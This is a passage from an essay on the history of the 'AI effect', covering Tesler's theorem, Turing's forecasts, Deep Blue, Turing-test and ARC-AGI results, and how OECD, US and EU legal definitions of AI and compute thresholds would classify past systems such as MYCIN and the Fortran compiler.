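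The quality of the advice was not the main disappointment. Yu and colleagues would have had no reason to retract their scores, and XCON was still performing satisfactorily when Digital decided to rewrite it. MYCIN's builders had expected people to adopt a program if it solved an important problem well, a belief they later called "naive".

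## Is intelligence whatever machines cannot yet do?

In the early 1980s, while companies were buying expert systems, people in computing were repeating a joke about AI, the field that had produced them. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, collected dated versions of it for the American Dialect Society's mailing list. "If it's useful, it isn't AI" appeared in May 1982, "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" that September, and "If it works, it isn't AI" in 1984, all anonymously. Each version gives a different reason for withholding the name. MYCIN would have remained AI under the first, because doctors never used it, but not under the second, because it displayed its rules to anyone who typed WHY.

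### Tesler, McCarthy and the slogans

The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Hofstadter's 1979 book quoted him as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. On his website's *CV* page, Tesler wrote that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", in about 1970. The only evidence that he said this then is his own memory. The oldest example of this wording that O'Toole lists is from 2017, when Garry Kasparov attributed it to Tesler.

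The two sentences are about different things. "AI" is the name of a research field, and researchers work on unsolved problems. In 1971 Donald Michie credited a colleague, Bertram Raphael, with a similar idea, that AI was a collective name for problems people did not yet know how to solve properly by computer. Symbolic integration moved from AI to the study of algorithms in this way, without anyone having to change their mind about intelligence.

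In explaining his own wording, Tesler accused many people of defining humanity partly by an intelligence they believe to be unique, which forces them to say that whatever a machine can do is something else. He said they treat animals the same way, which would make the habit much older than computers.

A third slogan, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is usually attributed to John McCarthy. O'Toole found no such attribution before October 2011, when Bertrand Meyer credited McCarthy with it after McCarthy's death. Moshe Vardi repeated it in an article the next year, and three widely read books on AI then cited Vardi. McCarthy may well have said it, but the books are not independent evidence that he did, because they all rely on the same late source.

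### Turing's two forecasts

Alan Turing noticed the pattern before any of the slogans existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that describing the method by which a machine could do something makes little impression, because people think that the method, "whatever it may be, for it must be mechanical", is rather base.

Turing did not want to settle whether machines can think by looking at how people used the word, because that would make the answer depend on something like a Gallup poll. He instead proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. He asked what would happen if a machine took the place of one of them. The game depends only on behaviour, as does the definition of machine thinking that Backus offered eight years later.

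Turing then made two forecasts. He thought that in about fifty years, a computer with a billion binary digits of storage (about 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed enough that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The second forecast is about the sort of thing a Gallup poll measures. It is also the opposite of Tesler's theorem, since Turing expected people to start applying the word "thinking" to machines.

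By 2000 neither forecast had come true. When Simon said in 1996 that Deep Blue was thinking, Searle contradicted him in the same newspaper story.

### The complaint as an argument

Written out in steps, the complaint behind Tesler's theorem is short:

1. People believe that a task requires intelligence.
2. A machine does the task.
3. The same people then deny that the task requires intelligence.
4. So they are judging machines by an unfair standard.

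The first three steps could all be true of someone who had just learned something. A person who believes that chess requires intelligence, and that a certain machine has none, has to give up one of these beliefs when the machine wins. They can credit the machine with intelligence or change their mind about chess, and neither choice is unfair in itself. The argument's conclusion also requires that people change their minds about the task only because a machine did it, and that they would have changed their minds whatever the machine was like.

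Turing's remark about base methods comes close to supplying that premise. Every machine works mechanically, so critics could object to its mechanical methods before anyone built it, and those who object afterwards cannot have learned the objection from watching it work. The writer Pamela McCorduck described the result in 1979, writing that each time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". The psychologist Benoît Monin heard people dismiss later systems in the same way, as mimicry and pattern matching. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports his answer, that people also learn by imitation and rely on plenty of faulty shortcuts. People also don't consider a chess master less intelligent because neurons produce the moves.

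This is a good argument against anyone who changes their standard, but it is harder to show that many people do. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said, in a lecture that Turing quotes, that a machine would equal a brain only when it wrote a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt". In 1996 a commentator in The Spokesman-Review said that human intelligence required consciousness, and asked whether Deep Blue worried that its wife was bored by the length of the games. Demanding feeling or consciousness may be unreasonable, but critics had done so for almost fifty years, throughout the work on checkers, theorem proving and expert systems. McCorduck's chorus may have included many people who had never believed that checkers required thought.

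### What chess turned out to require

Deep Blue chose its moves much as Samuel's checkers program had, but it could examine about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov lost the first game of their February 1996 match but won the match 4–2, according to Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. In May 1997 an improved version beat him 3.5–2.5. This was the first match Kasparov had ever lost, according to Chabris in *Brave New Chess World*.

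Hofstadter gave up his belief that chess requires thought after a single game, in a match that Deep Blue went on to lose. His reason did not depend on who won, although the change looks like the haste that Tesler complained about. Deep Blue had played so well without the general intelligence, or the interest in poetry, that he had expected to come with such skill. Its play was evidence that good chess does not require these things, and Wang's program had provided similar evidence about the proofs in *Principia Mathematica*.

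Kasparov drew a different conclusion from the same machine. In TIME's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he recalled that in the first game Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He dated his first glimpse of artificial intelligence to that moment, 4.45 in the afternoon on 10 February. As world champion he had good reason to protect the standing of chess, yet he applied the word "intelligence" to the machine in the same game that led Hofstadter to stop saying that chess requires thought.

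After Deep Blue's 1997 match, the AI researcher Drew McDermott noticed people "rushing to assure us" that the machine was not intelligent. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) replied that denying it thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it does not flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison to argue that a machine could play chess without thinking, with flying standing for playing chess and flapping for thinking. For McDermott, flying stood for thinking and flapping for the way people happen to do it. The comparison works equally well either way, so it cannot show which of them was right.

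Hofstadter's later remarks make it less likely that he was only defending human dignity. In a 2013 profile, quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he was still unimpressed by Deep Blue because its chess showed nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. But language models surprised him. In a later interview, quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he would never have thought that "deep thinking" could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He concluded that he had been naive about what such a simple mechanism could do, whereas someone determined to deny thought to machines would have used its simplicity as an excuse.

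People who dismiss language models would also find it much harder to use his defence about chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, but a language model that writes a proof can usually discuss poetry too. Someone who says that neither writing proofs nor discussing poetry requires intelligence needs a different argument, perhaps Jefferson's.

### Names that came too early

McDermott's own 1976 complaint about names like UNDERSTAND concerned the first step of the argument. He suggested giving such a loop a meaningless name, such as G0034, to see whether the programmer could convince anyone that it did part of the job of understanding. When people later refuse to say that such a program understands, they are withdrawing credit that nobody should have given. The General Problem Solver lost credit in this way, which is quite different from doing a task and getting no credit for it.

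The linguist Emily Bender applies a similar criticism to the whole field in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, recommend products and match photographs of faces. Using one name for all of them suggests that a single flexible thing does all this work, so each product's success makes the others more believable.

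Bender also argues that people accept the suggestion because they make sense of any text by imagining what its author meant, so they imagine a mind even when there isn't one. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning statements into questions. If a user typed "You hate me", it might reply "What makes you think I hate you?" It followed a short list of rules, and Weizenbaum thought anyone who saw them would realise it understood nothing. He was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. This tendency, the ELIZA effect, makes people credit a machine with too much intelligence, the opposite of the AI effect.

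Her argument works better for chatty or impressive-looking output than for results that a machine can check. Lean software accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Bun's Rust version had to pass tests. Neither check depended on anyone imagining an author. Her claim that all systems called AI are purpose-built also fits chess engines better than current language models, since a single model can write software and prove theorems. But she is right that a hospital can learn nothing about a face-matching program from a successful proof, and calling both systems AI makes that easy to forget.

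### A brand and a boundary

The historian Thomas Haigh thinks many of these arguments take the name too seriously. In his talk *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, he says that whether people called a piece of work AI depended more on who did it, where, and with whose money than on its technical content. His examples include theorem proving and speech recognition. A brand groups otherwise distinct products, suggests qualities that a buyer does not check, and can outlive everything it was first attached to.

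McCarthy had practical reasons for choosing the name "artificial intelligence". He later wrote that he wanted to escape association with cybernetics and not have to either accept its leader, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him. He had also edited a book that his colleague Claude Shannon insisted on calling *Automata Studies*, because Shannon found the alternatives too flashy. McCarthy was disappointed that the book attracted mostly mathematical papers on automata. *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (Artzi, 2025) quotes histories of the Dartmouth meeting in which several participants objected to the name. Newell and Simon preferred "complex information processing", although Simon had just told his students about a thinking machine.

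For a long time a small group decided what counted as artificial intelligence. Eight people wrote the AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and all of them had degrees from MIT or Stanford. By the early 1980s the leading textbooks no longer mentioned neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units, and people working on them called the subject pattern recognition or machine learning. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this sort of thing boundary-work. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he described how scientists present their work to win authority and resources for it and to keep rivals out.

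The brand could also become a liability. On a conference panel in 1984, McDermott imagined a collapse in which companies lose interest and everybody "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Haigh says all of this had happened by 1989. Neuron Data's later move from expert systems to "business rules" is consistent with this renaming.

The boundary moved again after about 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Neural networks became much more successful, and companies and newspapers began to call machine learning AI. According to Artzi, the historian Stephanie Dick has pointed out that researchers in machine learning did not choose the name, which came from outside through funding programmes and publicity.

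This is hard to explain as a double standard, or as a discovery that some task was easier than it looked. A neural network of 1990 and one of 2015 were the same kind of program, although the later one was far larger and better. People withheld the label "AI" while the technique was weak and applied it when the technique began to work, which is the reverse of "If it works, it isn't AI". Money and publicity explain the timing well, but they do not explain Hofstadter's remarks, since he had no product to sell and was talking about thought rather than the name of a field.

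### Experiments on moving the goalposts

Most of the evidence so far consists of remarks by well-known people. Erik Santoro and Monin tested the idea on larger numbers of ordinary people. They had noticed that people discussing the victories of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, became defensive and brought up what AI still could not do.

Researchers drew up a list of twenty human attributes. They thought people share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language, remembering things and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as humour, morality, beliefs and love. A survey of 200 people broadly confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all twenty, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

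In the main experiment, about 800 people then read one of two articles. Half read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Both groups rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits higher but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, did not rate the shared ones lower. Santoro told Simmons that "even if humans are no longer the best at logic," participants did not say that logic was less central to human nature.

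Santoro and Monin report four such experiments with nearly 5,000 participants in all. In one, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect, so it did not depend on the particular article. The experiments took place in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and the researchers wonder whether people who now use such models every day would react the same way.

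The results support part of Tesler's theorem, because people responded to news about machines by placing more weight on what machines lack. But the theorem implies that logic should come to seem less important, and it did so only relative to love, not in absolute terms. The question was also about being human rather than about intelligence, and a person can think humour is essential to humanity without believing that intelligence consists of it. Finally, the experimenters compared two groups of people at one moment, so the results don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

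Some ideas about what sets people apart from machines have changed little since 1950. That year, Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong and falling in love. These three closely resemble items on the 2023 list of distinctive traits. Turing's list also included using words properly, but Santoro and Monin could count language as a trait that people share with AI.

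*Moving the Goal Posts* extends the research to art, though it is not a replication. After ChatGPT's release, people in Reddit's art forums and critics on the website Artnet gave more weight to criteria that do not apply to AI. But that release is an odd date for visual art, since several image generators had become popular a few months earlier, and much else changed in the same period. A preregistered experiment is more convincing. Participants who evaluated an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one gave more weight to criteria that fit AI badly than did participants who saw only human work.

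Exposure to AI can also have the opposite effect. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports experiments in which people who saw a machine with social and emotional abilities credited it with a humanlike mind, and then judged other people to be less human. When the machine's abilities were incompatible with human ones, participants contrasted people with it instead. Reading about AI in general may therefore lead people to stress how they differ from it, while dealing with a friendly machine may lead them to overlook some of those differences.

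### Labels that advance

Companies can gain by claiming to use AI when they do not, which suggests that people do not only withdraw words like "intelligence" from machines. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for what it said were false claims about their use of AI. Bender lists products that companies presented as automatic while people did much of the work, including a shop's checkout system that relied on workers in India. In these cases the label covered work that no machine was doing. Governments can also promote the label. Since September 2026 the official American term for every kind of AI has been "Super Intelligence".

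Some writers think the more serious danger is that people will narrow the meanings of words until they apply to machines. *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* gives the example of "play", which in research on game-playing programs has come to mean making permissible moves in search of victory. Playing poker with friends involves more than that. "Fairness" has similarly become a mathematical constraint on a program's predictions. A researcher who says that a machine plays, or is fair, may be using a definition that leaves out whatever the machine cannot do. This is Tesler's theorem in reverse, and it is just as hard to tell a useful technical definition from a convenient one.

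Philosophers are now having this argument about the word "creative". Many definitions require a creator to act intentionally, which seems to exclude generative AI, although people often call its output creative. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) recommends a definition that neither excludes AI nor attributes consciousness to it. It also acknowledges that marketing could be driving the change in usage, and calls for research into whether people who describe AI as creative really mean it.

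### Passing Turing's test

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported that a language model had passed a version of Turing's test. Interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then had to say which was the person. The study has since appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives its results. Some models received only basic instructions, while others received a "persona", which Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, describes as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

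| System | Instructions | Interrogators who took it for the person | Interrogators who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Basic | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | Its 1966 rules | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% | 79% |

With the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real human. Turing's first forecast was much less demanding, requiring only that interrogators be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 and Llama met that standard even without a persona, 25 years later than he had forecast. ELIZA failed it but did slightly better than GPT-4o. In a second study, 205 new participants had fifteen minutes instead of five, but they still judged GPT-5 with a persona to be the human 59 per cent of the time, while ELIZA's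 share fell to 17 per cent.

Bergen now says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence. The models won by chatting informally, making typing mistakes and not knowing things, and he doubts that Turing had such traits in mind. But Turing had imagined something similar, so this may not be another case of moving the goalposts, though it could look like one. Turing wrote that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator. One of his sample answers, given after a thirty-second pause, puts the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 at 105,621, which is 100 too low.

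AI researchers had also stopped relying on the test long before any machine passed it. Haigh says they had played it down since the 1970s, and ELIZA had given them a reason by showing how little it takes to keep up one side of a conversation. People who doubted the test in 1975 and still doubted it in 2025 had not changed their standard. That charge fits people who treated the test as decisive until GPT-4.5 passed it, but it is hard to find many of them on record at both dates.

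Turing predicted that people would come to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. People now routinely say that models think and reason, and software companies label their products with these words, but Bender and others still contradict them.

### Chollet's puzzles

One way to avoid suspicion is to define intelligence before the next machine arrives. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, attempted this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are from the old. Skill alone does not count, because developers can give a system as much of it as they like by building in their own knowledge or supplying more training data. By this definition, Deep Blue's skill at chess was evidence of the intelligence of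 IBM's engineers.

Chollet also published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rules are new to the solver, so memorising earlier puzzles should help only a little.

When models became good at these puzzles, Chollet and his colleagues released harder ones. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), they reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 per cent on that version. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced a third version in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replacing the grids with small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. When it appeared in March, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, Astra had scored 100 per cent,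 according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Astra achieved the perfect score with a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. Adapting the set-up made a difference a little like the one the persona made in San Diego. In both cases the model had the ability, but how much of it appeared depended on arrangements people had made. This matters under Chollet's definition because an efficient learner should need less help from people.

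Chollet's definition of intelligence stayed the same through three versions of his test in seven years, although replacing the puzzles could look like the behaviour that Tesler mocked. The definition gives a reason for replacing them. Once developers know what a test is like, they can train for it, and a high score may then reflect preparation. This objection would be unfair only if Chollet could use it against every possible score. In December 2024 he set a stopping point, saying that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can any longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This criterion turns something close to Tesler's definition into a research programme. It shifts as machines improve, but a machine could eventually satisfy it.

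### Has general intelligence arrived?

The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* presents the phrase as raising the bar again, so that machines now had to be good at everything instead of one game. But the proposal for the Dartmouth meeting had already referred to simulating "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence", and Hofstadter had written about programs of general intelligence in 1979. Deep Blue met a narrow standard, winning at chess, that many people had taken as a sign of general intelligence.

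In the same November 2025 essay, Deni Ellis Béchard describes a friend who thinks AI already has humanlike intelligence and argues that people in 1995 would have agreed if they had seen current systems. They probably would have said so, but they would have been guessing from a demonstration, as Hofstadter was when he guessed from chess to poetry. If they assumed that anything so fluent must also learn from a week's experience as an employee does, they might have changed their minds after a longer look. Béchard himself feels that something is missing. He cites, among other evidence, an annual survey of the field that found complex reasoning was still a challenge, but the proofs of the following autumn have considerably weakened that part of his case.

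Bender would reject the question. She argues that researchers have repeatedly treated a large or varied set of test tasks as a stand-in for generality, and that "intelligence" in people is too poorly defined for anyone to say that a machine has matched it. Chollet's definition partly answers her, since it specifies what to measure without relying on any resemblance to people. His stopping rule does refer to people, but only to what they find easy.

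The answer has contractual consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under an agreement of October 2025, Microsoft would keep special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had achieved artificial general intelligence and a panel of experts verified the declaration. An advantage of this definition is that paid work is easier to observe than thought. But the panel would have to decide which year's work to use. De Prony's calculators earned their living by adding, which nobody now pays a person to do. If the panel counts only work that is still valuable when it meets, jobs that machines make almost free may drop off the list, and machines' success at them will no longer count towards the total.

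## Legal definitions of artificial intelligence tested on past systems

OpenAI and Microsoft can leave a hard case to a panel of experts, but companies need to know whether a law on AI covers a product before they sell it. Legislators have therefore mostly left the word "intelligence" out of the definition and described what the machine does.

People have already argued about old programs, and the builders explained how they worked, so these programs are a good test of the legal definitions. This section applies the definitions to the 1957 Fortran compiler, the Logic Theorist and MYCIN, as well as a coding agent from 2026. No court will have to rule on the Logic Theorist, but modern compilers and tax software have a lot in common with these programs.

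### The wording

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote the definition that others have copied most. In 2019 it defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to meet objectives set by people. It added that such systems have varying levels of autonomy.

According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the OECD Council revised the definition on 8 November 2023 to keep it technically accurate, partly because of generative AI. Under the new version, people no longer need to have defined the system's objectives, which can be "explicit or implicit". The definition now also includes the phrase "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" and adds "content" to the list of outputs.

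In January 2021, Congress enacted one of the United States' legal definitions of AI, using the OECD's 2019 wording almost unchanged. The definition is now section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. A further sentence in that section describes AI systems as perceiving an environment, turning their perceptions into models by automated analysis, and using "model inference" to formulate options.

A defence law that Congress passed in 2018 defines artificial intelligence very differently. It gives five descriptions, and a system needs to fit only one. One description covers systems that solve "tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action", and another covers systems "designed to think or act like a human". None of the other legal definitions in this section refers to tasks that need human abilities.

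The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Article 3(1) closely follows the OECD's 2023 wording but adds that an AI system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", a system that never adapts can still qualify. Recital 12, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems" and from systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

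The European Commission approved draft guidelines on this definition on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and adopted the final text in July. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) breaks Article 3(1) into seven elements and warns against applying the definition "mechanically".

### Element by element

The OECD and EU definitions share most of their elements, so one table can cover both. It omits adaptiveness, which is optional.

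| Element | Fortran compiler | Logic Theorist | MYCIN | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has an objective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works with some independence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Produces predictions, recommendations or decisions | Close | Close | Yes | Yes |
| Produces those or "content" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infers how to generate its outputs | Close | Close | Yes | Yes |
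| Can influence an environment | Yes | Close | Yes | Yes |

Even the answer in the top row depends on the date. The Logic Theorist was not yet running on a machine when Simon's family and students acted out its parts with cards, although they followed the same program that a machine later ran.

The independence requirement excludes almost no systems. The Commission counts a system as independent if it can produce an output that no person has controlled or exactly specified, even if someone had to type in all the information. MYCIN, whose users had to answer 50 or 60 questions, easily qualifies, as does a compiler that receives its input on a stack of cards.

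The 1957 Fortran compiler predicted how often a program would repeat each part and decided what to keep in the index registers, but these were internal steps. Its output was machine code and the Logic Theorist's was a proof, neither of which is obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. Both fit "content" much better, so when the OECD added that word to its definition with generative AI in mind, it also made it easier for the compiler to qualify as AI.

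The coding agent also meets the 2019 list, because it makes many decisions while writing code. It is less clear that people have defined all its objectives. Someone who sends it the manager's vague note about an accounting system has set a general aim, and the agent works out most of the specific ones. The 2023 wording avoids this problem by allowing implicit objectives.

The Logic Theorist could influence an environment only by printing a proof for somebody to read. The Commission says this element emphasises that AI systems "are not passive", and a program that only prints proofs fits it somewhat poorly. MYCIN never advised on a ward, but the definition requires only that its recommendations *can* have an influence, and a doctor could have followed them.

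### What counts as inferring

Most disputes under the EU Act are likely to be about the word "infers". The Commission cites an international standard that defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". This definition describes the Logic Theorist exactly. It also fits the Fortran compiler uncomfortably well, since the compiler worked out from a formula which instructions would calculate it, sometimes so indirectly that its builders thought it had made a mistake.

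People wrote every rule in both Fortran and MYCIN. Recital 12 seems to exclude Fortran from the definition of AI for that reason, but the Commission counts systems like MYCIN as AI. It names "early generation expert systems intended for medical diagnosis" as a prominent example, because such systems draw conclusions about a particular patient from knowledge that experts have encoded.

MYCIN's rules were statements about infections, separate from the code that combined them, whereas the Fortran compiler's rules were part of the translator itself. But this is a difference in how the programmers arranged their work. Programmers could rewrite a compiler as a list of rules with a separate engine to apply them, and it would still produce the same machine code. It is hard to see why that change should bring the compiler under a law about risks to the public.

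The Commission's own examples are not quite consistent, either. Later in the guidelines, it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the diagnostic systems it has already called AI.

The Commission also considers basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database or adding up a spreadsheet, to fall outside the definition. Compilers probably belong in this category, though the Commission does not mention them. It also excludes very simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The Commission accepts that such a predictor may technically be machine learning but excludes it "due to its performance".

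The guidelines also exclude "classical heuristics", and give the example of a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions without having learned from data. Deep Blue, which gave Kasparov his first glimpse of artificial intelligence, mostly worked like this, so it would probably not count as AI in Europe. Samuel's 1959 checkers program has a better claim because it adjusted its weights through play, although it was far weaker at its game. The exclusion also makes the Logic Theorist's status less certain, because it searched by rules of thumb. It probably still qualifies, since it drew logical conclusions from premises and the Commission lists deductive engines, symbolic reasoning and search methods among the techniques of AI.

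### Which definitions slide

| Definition | Fortran compiler | Logic Theorist | MYCIN | Coding agent | Fixed or sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Arguably | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Fixed |
| US Code | Arguably | Arguably | Probably | Yes | Fixed |
| US defence law, 2018 | Probably in 1957, probably not now | Yes | Probably | Yes | Partly sliding |
| OECD, 2023 | Arguably | Probably | Yes | Yes | Fixed |
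| EU AI Act, with the guidelines | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Yes | Mostly fixed |

MYCIN probably meets the US Code's definition, though the definition's sentence about models makes this less certain. MYCIN built up a structured record of a patient, which is a model in the ordinary sense. But engineers now tend to use "model inference" to mean running a model that has learned from data. If the Code uses the phrase that way, neither MYCIN nor the two older programs meet the definition.

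In the defence law, "tasks requiring human-like … cognition" has the same ambiguity as Parnas's first definition of AI. If a task requires human-like cognition only when nothing else can do it, the description stops applying as soon as an ordinary program succeeds. In 1957 an expert could have testified that writing efficient machine code took a skilled person's thought, and Backus came close to writing this himself, but no expert would testify to that now. If the phrase instead refers to what a person needs to do the task, the set of tasks it covers doesn't change as programs improve, but it includes those done by a pocket calculator.

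The Logic Theorist clearly meets this law's definition of artificial intelligence, because Newell and Simon designed it to solve problems as people do. Wang's program meets it less clearly, since Wang deliberately avoided imitating people. Whether a program qualifies therefore depends on its builder's intent, which a regulator may find difficult to establish and a company can easily describe differently.

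The EU definition's main test is a list of techniques, but it also relies on the word "traditional", which, like "modern", changes its reference over time. The Commission makes this fairly explicit in its discussion of optimisation methods, where it writes that one sign of basic data processing is that a system "has been used in consolidated manner for many years". By that standard, a technique can stop being AI through long and successful use, which is the AI effect in official advice. Long use is only an indication, and it applies to only one category of software, but if regulators applied it more widely, any technique would eventually meet that standard.

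The Commission describes its guidelines as not binding and "designed to evolve over time", and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

How much these errors matter depends on what the law does with the definition. The OECD's wording probably includes compilers, but this has no legal effect because the OECD's principles are recommendations. In the EU, the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the AI Act. Wrongly excluding a system is more serious. The Commission's guidelines list logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that lenders use to estimate whether an applicant will repay, among the established methods in their discussion of excluded software. If that takes a lender's scoring system outside the Act, an applicant it rejects has less protection than one rejected by a neural network for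 the same loan, perhaps for the same reasons.

### A new name for the same definition

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) is an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September. It tells the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old terms and to "not acknowledge the usage" of them, as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The order's stated reason, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), is that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people began to speak of artificial intelligence. Trump made the same point in December when he said, "It's not artificial, it's super."

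The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing definition of artificial intelligence in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). An earlier order from January 2025, which *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces, used the same section to define "artificial intelligence". The government has therefore given one legal definition two names in less than two years. In the technology industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Under the order, MYCIN would probably count as a Super Intelligence, and the Fortran compiler arguably would too.

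The change does not immediately alter existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), which warns that federal language may drift away from industry standards and state laws. That drift has already begun in California, where the governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies have mostly complied with Trump's order, but Giella found both terms on their websites. The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, and half of the twelve projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions.

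The legal scope could still change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new legal definition. Only Congress can enact one. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has said that Congress will reserve "super intelligence" for frontier language models at or near superintelligence, so the term may end up with a narrower meaning in statutes than on agency websites.

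The OECD did the reverse in 2023, when it changed what its definition covers and kept the name "AI system". A historian who tracked only the names would find a major change in 2026 and none in 2023. The order gave a grander name to every system the government already called AI, from the strongest language model to the simplest recommendation program. Nobody had to test any of these systems or withdraw a claim about them to follow the order.

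### Counting operations

Some laws avoid the argument over intelligence by using a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a legal rule applies. The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties, if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models trained with fewer operations. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, used the same figure and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

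A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the top speed of a leading AI chip in the early 2020s, would take more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand of them running continuously would take just under four months.

A count of training operations appeals to regulators partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It also excludes the Fortran compiler, the Logic Theorist and MYCIN, since none of them was trained and the count for each is zero. A threshold of 10^26 operations will also mean the same thing in fifty years.

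In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on the training of its models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. They included some that had advanced the frontier of what AI could do. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes a passage adding that "in many cases they used considerably less". The figures cover the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter on backslashN's page noted that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more.

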